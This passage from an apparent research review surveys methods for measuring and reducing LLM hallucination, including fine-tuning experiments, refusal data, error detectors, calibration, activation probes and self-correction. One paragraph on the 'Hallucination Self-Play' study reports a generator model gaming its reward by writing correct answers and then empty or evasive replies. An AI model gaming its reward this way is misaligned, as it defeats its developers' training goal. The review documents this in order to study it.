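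Here k is the share of the training set made up of known examples that the model has learned, u is the same for Unknown examples, and accuracy is in percent. If the training set is half known and half Unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned all of the known half and none of the Unknown half. Once the model has learned both halves, predicted accuracy falls to 36.4%, slightly below the formula's value before the model has learned any examples.

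The effect is starker if all the training facts are of one kind:

| Facts in the training set | Test accuracy, early stop | Test accuracy, 50 passes | Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 95.5% |

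The model that memorised only Unknown facts missed 44% of the questions that the base model had reliably answered correctly. Training only on facts that the model could already recall reliably did not give the best results either. The MaybeKnown examples seem to have given the model practice at recalling facts that it could recall only some of the time.

This tests Schulman's prediction only indirectly. He was concerned with a model that asserts things it has never known, whereas Gekhman and colleagues measured how well a model could still use what it did know. The model had no option to abstain, so they took falling accuracy as a sign of hallucination. The results also don't show whether the model learned a habit of guessing or whether the new facts overwrote some of the old ones. Accuracy also fell on types of question that had not appeared in training, though by less than half as much,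 which is some evidence for a habit. Either way, the practical advice is to stop training early or remove the facts the model doesn't know from the training data.

### Better training text, worse models

If training on unfamiliar facts causes hallucination, making the training answers more accurate could backfire, and Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) found in *FLAME* that it did. They wanted to train the small model Llama-2 7B to write more accurate biographies. The obvious teacher was the same model with retrieval, which let it draw on fetched documents as it wrote. Its biographies were much more accurate than those the model wrote from memory.

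The models were trained on biographies of 500 people and tested on 183 others, and their output was scored with FActScore. The last two columns give the average number of supported and unsupported claims per biography.

| Model | FActScore | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
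| Fine-tuned on the retrieval-backed ones | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies ranked by FActScore | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO, retrieval-backed preferred to own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

In supervised fine-tuning, the better text did about two points worse. Preference training went much worse, with the model producing about 13 more unsupported claims per biography than the base model, and fewer supported ones. In every training pair, the preferred biography was the one written with access to documents. The model couldn't see those documents, so it probably learned that biographies should be full of details and made the details up.

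In the row with the best result among the trained models, the model wrote all the training text, but the preferred biographies were chosen using FActScore, which checks them against Wikipedia. The improvement therefore depended on information from outside the model. Other experiments make the selection with a probe that reads the model's internal activations. The gain over the base model was modest, and some of it may come from fitting the metric, because FActScore was used for both training and testing.

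General assistants raise a further difficulty because some requests, such as one for a story about a pig on the moon, don't call for facts. In the full method, Lin and colleagues trained Llama-2 70B after having a model sort 3,200 instructions by whether they required factual answers. For the factual ones, they replaced the human-written example answers with the base model's own answers, and they kept the human answers for the rest. In the preference stage, they added pairs chosen by a retrieval-based fact checker and discarded any pair whose two answers differed widely in how well they followed the instruction.

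FActScore on biographies was 5.6 points higher than after the standard procedure, and a GPT-4 grader preferred the new model's answers to general instructions about as often as the standard model's (51.2% of the time). The human-written answers were good, but like the retrieval-backed biographies, they harmed factual accuracy because they drew on knowledge the model lacked. Lin and colleagues mention that their model tended to give less detail on unfamiliar topics, so part of the improvement comes from leaving things out.

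### A teacher with better eyesight

The same thing can happen when the evidence is in the prompt but the student can't perceive it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, trained LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that answers questions about images, on detailed descriptions by a stronger model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The stronger model identified small details such as a mouse beside a laptop and a floor lamp in the background. After training, the student also described small objects, but often ones that weren't in the image. In one picture, it added a mirror above the fireplace and a blue wall.

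On the AMBER benchmark, the share of LLaVA's descriptions that contained a hallucination doubled from 31.2% to 62.7% after training on 10,000 of the stronger model's descriptions. Training on 10,000 of its own left the figure almost unchanged at 30.6%. In a separate test with training sets of 2,500 to 10,000 descriptions, the results got worse as more of the stronger model's descriptions were used. Length may account for some of the doubling, since a longer description has more chances to include an error. Invented objects rose much less as a share of all the objects LLaVA mentioned, from 7.6% to 9.2%.

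Training the model on its own descriptions avoided the harm but brought no real benefit. To get a benefit, Chen and colleagues had to select among the descriptions. Their method has the model write many alternative continuations and judge whether each sentence mentions something absent from the image. It also checks complete descriptions against the dataset's list of objects in the image, so the name "self-calibration" is not fully accurate. On another benchmark, one round using only the model's own judgements reduced the share of descriptions with invented objects from 49% to about 46%. Adding the object lists and a quality score reduced it to 32%.

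### Practising on lists of names

Synthetic text works better when it trains a skill that the model can apply to whatever is in the prompt. In *Teaching Language Models to Hallucinate Less with Synthetic Tasks*, Jones, Palangi and colleagues (2023) looked for a task on which models often hallucinate and a simple program can detect the hallucinations. They chose a task in which the prompt gives a list of random names and asks for, say, the first five people whose first names start with E. Any name in the answer that isn't on the list is a hallucination. A program can generate as many of these exercises as needed, each with its one correct answer.

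The two models tested, Orca and Vicuna, each with 13 billion parameters, were surprisingly bad at the task. They gave the exact answer less than 1% of the time, and fewer than 17% of their answers included only names from the list.

The method, SynTra, trains on 100,000 of these exercises. In its main version, training leaves the model's parameters fixed and instead adjusts a string of numbers appended to the system message, the standing instruction that comes before every prompt. This is meant to work like a general instruction to stick to the source. To stop the model from picking up quirks of the exercise, Jones and colleagues also trained it to keep its original output on 50,000 ordinary reading-comprehension prompts.

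They then tested the models on answering web queries from retrieved passages, summarising meetings, and writing clinical reports from doctor-patient conversations. The table shows the percentage of outputs that GPT-4 judged to contain something the source didn't support.

| Model and version | Web queries | Meetings | Clinical reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca, original | 12.2 | 18.1 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
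| Orca, system message trained | 10.5 | 15.8 | 28.6 | 18.3 |
| Orca, whole model trained | 19.6 | 28.0 | 47.0 | 31.5 |
| Vicuna, original | 26.2 | 31.4 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
| Vicuna, system message trained | 24.6 | 33.3 | 42.3 | 33.4 |
| Vicuna, whole model trained | 21.1 | 29.4 | 50.5 | 33.7 |

Surprisingly, practice with lists of names improved clinical reports. But Orca's average reduction of 7.5 points comes mostly from those reports, and hallucination fell by only about two points on each of the other tasks. Vicuna improved less, and its meeting summaries got slightly worse when only the system message was trained.

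Training all of Orca's parameters made it hallucinate more on average, although it did well on the name questions. Jones and colleagues suspect that the model learned accidental features of the training task. For example, correct answers to the name questions never contain line breaks, so a model might learn to avoid them and then stop abruptly where a list should begin. Training all of Vicuna's parameters without the reading-comprehension prompts raised its average hallucination rate to 58.2%.

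Jones and colleagues counted medical terms in the clinical reports to check whether the models were just writing less. With a trained system message, Orca used 19% fewer terms that were absent from the conversation and only 1% fewer that were present. Vicuna used 32% and 15% fewer, respectively, so it also lost a good deal of accurate detail. Orca's improvement looks more like a real reduction in hallucination.

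### Questions about a television

In *Winning Big with Small Models*, Lewis, White and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the small Llama-3-8B on different sets of questions and answers to compare several sources of training text. The model's task was to answer customers' questions about a Samsung television, using passages the system retrieved from the manual.

Paid annotators wrote the 534 questions in one set but no answers, so Llama-3 wrote the answers, and either a researcher or GPT-4o corrected them. The other two sets were fully synthetic. A model wrote two questions with answers for each of 208 sections of the manual, giving 416 pairs per set. Llama-3 wrote one set (self-training) and GPT-4o wrote the other (distillation), and GPT-4o cleaned both. Three linguistics students then judged each model's answers to 100 test questions. Half of these came from a noisy collection of community forum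 questions, many of which couldn't be answered from the manual.

| Model | FActScore | Answers with hallucinations | Answers without any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, no fine-tuning | 90.8% | 13 | 75 |
| GPT-4o, no fine-tuning | 93.2% | 9 | 88 |
| Crowdsourced questions, corrected by hand | 88.1% | 14 | 69 |
| Crowdsourced questions, corrected by GPT-4o | 89.7% | 13 | 70 |
| Synthetic, written by GPT-4o | 91.2% | 9 | 78 |
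| Synthetic, written by Llama-3 | 92.1% | 7 | 82 |
| The same, with "I don't know" examples | 94.6% | 6 | 91 |

FActScore here covers only the 50 regular questions. The synthetic sets did better than the crowdsourced ones, and the set generated by the small model did at least as well as the one generated by the large model. Most of these differences are too small to mean much with so few questions. Only the last model had significantly more error-free answers than the original Llama-3.

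Llama-3 wrote the synthetic pairs used for self-training, but GPT-4o cleaned them. When a larger version of Llama-3 replaced GPT-4o in cleaning the crowdsourced set, FActScore fell to 82.0%. People contributed only the questions in the crowdsourced set, so the experiment compares human questions with synthetic ones. The synthetic questions were more uniform and more predictable for Llama-3.

Familiarity seems to matter in its own right. Lewis and colleagues measured the perplexity of each synthetic question and answer for the original Llama-3, and compared the two versions for each passage. They then made two new training sets, both half by GPT-4o and half by Llama-3, one with the more familiar (lower-perplexity) examples from each source and the other with the less familiar ones. On the larger set of human-written questions, training on the more familiar examples led to a FActScore of 91.0%,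 compared with 88.3% for the less familiar ones, a statistically significant difference. The closed-book experiments showed the same pattern. Here, though, the manual supplied the facts, so unfamiliar wording or detail may be harmful even when the model doesn't have to invent anything.

### How GPT-4 corrected itself

OpenAI used a model's ability to compare an answer with its source in training GPT-4. The GPT-4 technical report (2023) describes a procedure for what it calls closed-domain hallucinations, those in source-based tasks:

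1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. In a new request, GPT-4 receives the prompt and the answer and lists any hallucinations. If it finds none, the procedure ends there.
3. GPT-4 rewrites the answer without the hallucinations on the list.
4. GPT-4 checks the rewritten answer in the same way. If it finds no hallucinations, OpenAI keeps the original and the rewritten answer as a pair, with the second marked as better. Otherwise the cycle repeats, up to five times.

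The pairs were used to train the reward model, which learns from comparisons how to grade answers during reinforcement learning. Both answers come from GPT-4 and differ mainly in the removed claims, so the reward model doesn't learn from them to favor details that only a better-informed writer could supply. This avoids the problem with the retrieval-backed biographies. The weak point is the second step, because GPT-4 can overlook a hallucination and leave it in the answer marked as better.

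For facts that the prompt doesn't contain, OpenAI instead collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as not factual, along with further labelled comparisons. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 29 percentage points higher than the latest GPT-3.5 model at avoiding closed-domain hallucinations and 19 points higher at avoiding open-domain ones. The two models differed in many other ways, so these figures don't show how much the synthetic pairs contributed.

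### Writing "I don't know" examples

The best model in the television study was trained on 100 extra examples of declining to answer. Lewis and colleagues made them by pairing existing questions with random passages instead of the right ones and having Llama-3 respond. Llama-3 was asked how to select Dynamic mode, given a passage about video compression, and replied that it could find nothing about Dynamic mode in that section. Nobody has to check whether declining is correct, because a random passage will rarely contain the answer.

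Closed-book questions come with no passage to swap. Whether a model should decline depends on what it knows, and Schulman argues that training does harm if developers either overestimate or underestimate that knowledge. Developers therefore test the model first. In its Llama 3 report (2024), Meta starts from the principle that later training should teach the model to know what it knows, not add knowledge. Meta took snippets of pretraining text and had Llama 3 write a factual question about each, then answer it several times without the snippet. Llama 3 then used the snippet to judge whether the answers were correct and informative. When they were consistently informative but wrong, Llama 3 wrote a refusal to use as the training answer.

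Almost everything in this procedure is synthetic, but the facts come from the snippet. Meta also collected a limited set of human-labelled data for sensitive topics on which the pretraining text is often contradictory or incorrect.

Microsoft's report on Phi-4 (2024), a 14-billion-parameter model, describes a similar method based on trivia questions with known answers. Microsoft ran the model several times on each question to estimate how often it was right. It then used GPT-4o to write a correct answer, a refusal, and an unanswerable variant of the question. The training set paired the question with the correct answer if Phi-4 was usually right, and with the refusal if it wasn't. It always paired the unanswerable variants with refusals. Microsoft also made preference pairs ranking correct answers above refusals and refusals above wrong answers.

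During this training, Phi-4 gave wrong answers to a smaller share of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. But its headline score was lower than the base model's, because the scoring gives too little credit for declining to answer. Microsoft judged the new behaviour better anyway.

These examples fit only the model that Microsoft or Meta tested. A refusal that is right for Phi-4 may teach a more knowledgeable model to refuse questions it could answer, and a refusal copied from a stronger model reflects the limits of that model's knowledge. Self-produced data has a clear advantage over anything a teacher model could write here, because the examples need to match what the student model can and can't answer.

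### False text for training detectors

Developers also deliberately generate false text to train detectors, which are models that flag hallucinations and might later serve as graders. Detectors need many examples of errors, and people are slow to find and label them. Because developers request the errors in synthetic text, they know from the start where each one is.

In *HAD*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) divided hallucinations into 11 types, from contradicting the input to inventing a person. They took correct outputs from existing datasets for tasks such as summarising, dialogue and mathematics, and used GPT-4o to introduce a given type of error into each. GPT-4o also checked the altered outputs, and 82% passed. Together with some unaltered outputs, these made up 90,172 training examples. The detectors fine-tuned on them learned to name the type of error, mark the incorrect words and correct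 them.

The largest of these, built on the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, distinguished hallucinated outputs from correct ones 89% of the time on a test set that the researchers had checked by hand, compared with 63% for GPT-4o. But the errors in this test came from the same process as the training data. On FaithBench, which uses errors that recent models made by accident when summarizing, the detector's balanced accuracy was only 52%, where guessing would give 50%. A version that only answered yes or no reached 58%, slightly ahead of GPT-4o's 56%. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that injected errors can't capture the full variety of natural ones.

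They also found that the detector often missed wrong facts. Its F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found, was only 36% on errors of factual recall and 27% on errors of factual inference, such as confusing two people or periods. A detector that hasn't learned when a bridge opened can't spot the wrong year, however many false sentences it has trained on. When they gave it a passage from Wikipedia, its F1 rose to 52% on inference errors but by only two points on recall errors.

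Another limit is that a fixed set of errors becomes too easy for the detector. In *Hallucination Self-Play*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) address this by training the detector together with a generator that writes the errors. Both start as copies of the same small model. The generator reads a question and some documents and writes an answer that the documents don't support. The detector then judges the answer ten times. If it catches the error three times, the generator's reward is 0.7, and if it catches it nine times, the reward is 0.1. An error that the detector never catches gets a reward of zero, because the detector may be unable to learn from it. Once the generator has improved, the researchers freeze it, train the detector on its output, and repeat the cycle.

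The generator soon began exploiting its reward by writing correct answers, which are very hard to detect as hallucinations. Yang and colleagues then rewarded only answers that left out the dataset's correct answer or introduced names found in neither the question nor the documents. In a manual check of ten outputs, nine were real hallucinations with these safeguards, while none were without the reward rule. The generator also produced empty and evasive replies, which now carry a penalty.

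On RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with human-labelled hallucinations, three rounds raised the average F1 of a 7-billion-parameter detector that reasons before it answers from 70.1% to 74.3%. GPT-4o scored 74.5%. A second experiment, on a wider set of benchmarks, compared the changing generator with a fixed one. With the changing generator, a smaller detector's score rose from 82.5% to 83.8% and then 84.4%. With a fixed generator and the same amount of training, it rose to 83.3% in the first round and fell to 73.6% in the second.

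Yang and colleagues describe this as improvement without external supervision, but that is true only of the explanations the detector writes. The detector starts with human labels from RAGTruth, and the reward rule depends on the answer key of a question-answering dataset. A simpler detector that learned directly from the human labels and gave verdicts without reasoning scored 78.9% before any self-play and 80.5% after one round.

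## Can a model tell which of its own statements are false?

Detectors like these learn from errors that people or answer keys have labelled. Developers could avoid much of the expense of labelling if the model that wrote an answer could also judge it. Self-judgement can help if the model finds judging easier than answering, or if it holds information that its answers don't use. Neither condition holds for a question about the birthday of someone who doesn't appear in the training text.

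*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the answers a model tends to write differ from the answers it judges correct. The researchers asked Gemma-2-9B, a small open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. Volvo Buses makes this bus, but BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The table compares the probability that Gemma writes each answer, the probability it gives to "true" when asked whether the answer is correct, and the score from a probe that reads its internal activations.

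| Answer | Writing it | Calling it true | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW (wrong) | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group (wrong) | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| Volvo Buses (right) | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |

Gemma never wrote "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. When asked about that answer directly, Gemma accepted it, but it also accepted the BMW answers. Only the probe ranked both right answers above all the wrong ones.

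Researchers usually score such signals by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. AUROC measures ranking, not calibration. A model that is 91% confident in every right answer and 90% confident in every wrong one has an AUROC of 1, even though it is far too confident in its wrong answers.

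### Asking the model how sure it is

The most direct signal is the probability that a model gives to the words of its answer. This probability reflects doubt about the wording as well as the fact, because it is split between equivalent answers such as "Paris" and "the city of Paris". Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided this problem by using a multiple-choice question. They had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its proposed answer and asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false. The probability that the model gives to "(A)" is its P(True).

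They tested base models from Anthropic with up to 52 billion parameters. Answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than the model's answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. It became reasonably calibrated with 20 examples, each labelled true or false. Those labels came from an answer key, so the best version of the method did not rely only on the model's own judgement.

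Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly before proposing any answer. They sampled 30 answers to each question and checked them against the answer key. For example, if 20 were right, the training target was two thirds. They called the model's prediction P(IK), for "I know". The table gives its AUROC for the 52-billion-parameter model.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four kinds |
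|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Story completion | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| School mathematics | 0.62 | 0.75 |

What the model learned from trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to stories and code. It's also unclear how much of this ability is self-knowledge, because a model could do well by learning which questions are hard for any model. Kadavath and colleagues compared two similarly capable models with different pretraining data. Each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's, so at least part of what each had learned was specific to itself.

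A model is also a poor judge of its own answers because it already found the wrong ones likely. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tended to rate their own answers as more plausible, and that models of every size could more easily judge answers written by smaller models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites work by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showing that chat models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's. A developer can hide the source of an answer, but a second copy of the model judging it still has the same false beliefs as the first.

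### Comparing repeated answers

A developer can ask a model the same question several times and see whether the answers agree, instead of asking it how sure it is. This is how the developer in the birthday example found the 200 dates that her model hadn't learned. Longer answers are harder to compare than birthdays because two answers can have the same meaning in different words.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore compare meanings. They sample ten answers to a question and group those that mean the same thing. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model (GPT-3.5 in their main tests) decides. In the simpler of their two versions, the probability of a meaning is its share of the ten answers, and semantic entropy is

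SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c),

where the sum runs over the groups c and p(c) is the share of answers in each group.

Suppose a model answers ten times where the imaginary chemist was born. Six answers mean Graz, three mean Vienna and one means Linz. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| All Graz | 0 |
| 5 Graz, 5 Vienna | 0.69 |
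| 6 Graz, 3 Vienna, 1 Linz | 0.90 |
| Ten different towns | 2.30 |

If the calculation treated each wording as a separate answer, ten ways of saying "Graz" would score 2.30, the same as ten different towns. Semantic entropy does not directly estimate the chance of being right. In the table, an even split between two towns has a lower entropy than the 6–3–1 split, although its most common answer has a smaller share.

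Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real search queries and mathematical word problems, using open chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Its average AUROC was 0.79. P(True) scored 0.70, and entropy calculated from the wording scored 0.69, as did a classifier trained on the models' activations. A score of 0.79 is useful, but a randomly chosen wrong answer still looked more certain than a randomly chosen right one about a fifth of the time. Some mistakes came from how the method grouped answers. When a model gave the date of a product launch sometimes as "1998" and sometimes as "1 October 1998", the method counted two meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as unreliable.

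The researchers split biographies written by GPT-4 into atomic claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and they calculated the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 claims about 21 little-known people, this method identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

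Comparing a model's repeated answers to a question can reveal only errors that vary between answers. Farquhar and colleagues call these errors confabulations, a term that excludes errors a model makes consistently because its training text was wrong. A model that has learned a popular misconception may repeat it ten times, which gives a semantic entropy of zero. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact checkers at the British charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. They found a handful of clear inconsistencies, but also outdated information presented as current. Repeating the question would expose the inconsistencies but not an outdated figure that a chatbot gives every day.

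### How post-training changes confidence

Sampling works best when the share of a model's samples that give an answer matches the chance that the answer is right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that base models have this property when they answer immediately. When about 60% of a base model's answers to a question mean the same thing, such as "Graz", that answer is right about 60% of the time. Even models with under a billion parameters were well calibrated in this sense. Base models became underconfident when they reasoned through mathematics problems before answering.

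Post-training can also worsen calibration. In the GPT-4 plots that Kalai and colleagues reprint, the model is clearly less well calibrated after reinforcement learning than before. One reason is that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. If a guess with a 70% chance of being right earns more than any alternative, training pushes the model to give that guess every time.

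This damage is sometimes repairable. Kadavath and colleagues found that assistants trained with reinforcement learning looked badly calibrated, but dividing their log-probabilities by a temperature of 2.5 and rescaling largely fixed this on three tests. On a true-or-false question, the adjustment turns a confidence of 99% into 86% and one of 90% into 71%. It keeps the answers in the same order of confidence, so it improves calibration without changing the AUROC. A developer needs it to make the model abstain below 75% confidence, but not to pick which of two answers is more likely to be true. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive training might distort confidence in ways that no single temperature can fix.

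Recent chat models also have trouble sampling from a distribution described in the prompt. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compares base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen. On a scale from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for no overlap, the tuned versions were further from the target than the base versions by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. This is a different skill from answering factual questions, but the result is a reason for caution about treating a chat model's samples as a direct measure of its uncertainty. The samples do retain some useful information, since the semantic entropy results also came from chat models.

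### Reading the activations

At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that an answer is correct. Researchers fit the weights using answers already labelled right or wrong. The probe therefore needs outside information during training, but it can then score new answers without it.

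Gekhman and colleagues used such probes to test whether models hold more factual knowledge than they express. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They measured knowledge by taking pairs of one right and one wrong answer and counting how often a scoring method ranked the right one higher. Averaged over the models, the probe scored 40% higher in relative terms than the best method based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma but 14% for Llama, mainly because P(True) worked well on Llama.

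The probe's training questions were different from its test questions, so it couldn't have memorised the answers. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question also ruled out the possibility that the probe was only detecting hard questions.

For about 7% of questions, a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, yet the probe ranked that answer above every wrong candidate. The practical benefit is limited because no method that only selects among the model's samples can recover such an answer. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. A majority vote over the samples raised this to 22.0%, and choosing the answer that the probe ranked highest raised it to 23.7%. When the researchers added the right answer to the candidates wherever sampling had missed it, the probe's top choice was right 32.0% of the time.

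Probes can score almost perfectly on a single dataset. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) reports a probe AUROC of at least 0.997 on the question-answering part of HaluEval and 0.90 to 0.93 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. Sampling methods performed at chance on HaluEval. But HaluEval pairs each right answer with a false one that ChatGPT wrote on request, so a probe may be detecting differences in style as well as truth. A sampling method that measures disagreement about the question would give both answers in a pair the same score, which would explain the chance-level result.

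*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tests probes on datasets they weren't trained on. Both simple probes and more complex detectors performed close to random, even when the new questions had a similar format. This is a serious weakness in a training signal because a model's answers change as it learns and may soon differ from those the probe was trained on.

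*Grounding Probes* (2026) describes source-based tests in which a model other than the one that wrote the answer reads the source and the answer, and a probe on that model's activations predicts whether the source supports the answer. The probe's AUROC on RAGTruth was 0.894, or 0.859 when calculated within each task and then averaged, which removes the benefit of recognising tasks with more hallucinations. So in source-based tasks, much of the signal is available to any capable model that reads the text and doesn't depend on information internal to the model that wrote the answer.

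Finding an error in a model's activations also does not provide a way to remove it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tests whether the same activation direction can be used both to detect hallucinations and to correct them, and reports a robust asymmetry between detection and correction.

### Errors about facts that the model knows

Evidence gathered without a probe also suggests that models fail to use some of their knowledge. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) reports that on questions from the DBpedia database, Llama-3-8B's top answer was right 17.2% of the time, but its top five included a right answer 57.9% of the time. Some of those right answers may be guesses, since a list of five large cities in a state often includes its capital, whether or not the model has learned which city that is.

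*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) finds a similar pattern in much larger models. By its measure, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the tested facts but failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when answering directly. Reasoning before answering reduced these failures to 11–12%. Recall failures accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors.

These facts don't fit the usual division between knowledge a model has and knowledge it lacks. Training could make them easier to recall without adding information to the model.

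Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, designed a test called TrapQA to distinguish between a model lacking knowledge and a model failing to use knowledge it has. They took pairs of similar scientists from Wikipedia and had Gemini write a description that fitted both, followed by a fact that ruled one of them out. The model being tested must choose between the two names based on the description. In the paper's example, it must choose whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions but did not formulate special relativity. A model may choose Einstein because he is strongly associated with special relativity, even though the word "not" rules him out.

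For each of the 2,925 questions, they also asked the model separately about the decisive fact for each scientist, and counted a fact as known if the model got that separate question right. The models had no search or other tools. Across eight combinations of model and setting, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. In the table, "thinking" means reasoning that the model writes before answering.

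| Model and setting | Errors | Errors when both facts are known | Share of all errors with both facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9% | 19.0% | 60.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2% | 2.6% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 37.2% | 34.5% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, reasoning | 10.6% | 6.0% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low thinking | 2.5% | 2.0% | 78.1% |
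| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high thinking | 3.1% | 2.6% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8% | 7.9% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2, high thinking | 10.3% | 6.2% | 53.0% |

With low thinking, Claude got both separate questions right for 76% of the pairs, but chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. Across all eight settings, models got both separate questions wrong in at most 5.5% of their errors. When the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the models made no errors in six of the eight settings. The models could compare the two scientists, but often failed to recall the relevant facts when doing so.

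This is good evidence that some hallucinations are failures to use knowledge. It doesn't show how common they are, because Hu and colleagues built the questions to be confusing and gave the models no option to abstain. A model may also get a separate question right by luck. Gemini's low error rates are especially uncertain because it helped write the questions. The researchers couldn't inspect the training data, so the explanation that strong associations cause the failures is less certain than the failures are. A simple preference for famous names doesn't explain the failures, because models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

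In a second set of 500 questions, the prompt included the decisive fact. Hu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, presumably because the distance is short, even though the car must be there to be washed. On everyday choices of this sort, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek without reasoning.

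Even when a model knew the relevant facts, its uncertainty mostly failed to reveal its mistakes. On the smaller Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the scientist questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53 and three types of probe scored between 0.57 and 0.66. A checker that could read both scientists' profiles reached 0.99. Hu and colleagues suggest asking the model for the relevant facts separately and comparing them with its final answer, but they leave testing this to future work.

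### Asking a model to correct itself

Models can also review an answer in words and rewrite it. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested this on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and other models of the time. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again using its own feedback. In one version, the model went through two rounds without help. In the other, the researchers used an answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

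| Model and test | First answer | Two rounds, no answer key | With answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9 | 74.7 | 84.3 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 41.8 | 89.7 |
| GPT-3.5, closed-book questions | 26.0 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5 | 89.0 | 97.5 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| GPT-4, closed-book questions | 49.0 | 43.0 | 59.0 |

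Without the answer key, every final score was lower than the first. In school mathematics, GPT-3.5 usually kept its answer, but when it changed one, it was more likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The wording of the request also affected the results. With a neutral request to verify the answer, GPT-4 Turbo's final score was about the same as its first. The closed-book test had only 100 questions, so differences between its scores are less reliable.

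The improvements with the answer key partly reflect extra attempts. The common-sense questions have five options. If GPT-3.5 had guessed at random among the remaining options each time it was wrong, two retries would have corrected half of its errors and raised its score to about 88%, close to the 89.7% it achieved.

Debate among several copies of a model didn't solve the problem either. Three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds, giving nine responses in total, got 83.0% of the mathematics questions right, while a majority vote over nine independent answers got 88.2%. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them given the error location* (2023) reports that models can correct a mistake when told where it is, so the difficulty seems to lie in finding it.

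Later models do better on some tasks when they reason before giving a final answer, which lets them check intermediate steps. In TrapQA, more thinking cut Claude's error rate by about three quarters and DeepSeek's by slightly less, but it barely helped GPT-5.2, and Gemini made a few more errors. This test differs from the 2023 experiment because the models weren't reviewing a finished answer. More reasoning also gives a model more chances to recall a fact, so the improvement may not come from noticing mistakes.

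## What happens when a model is trained on its own judgements?

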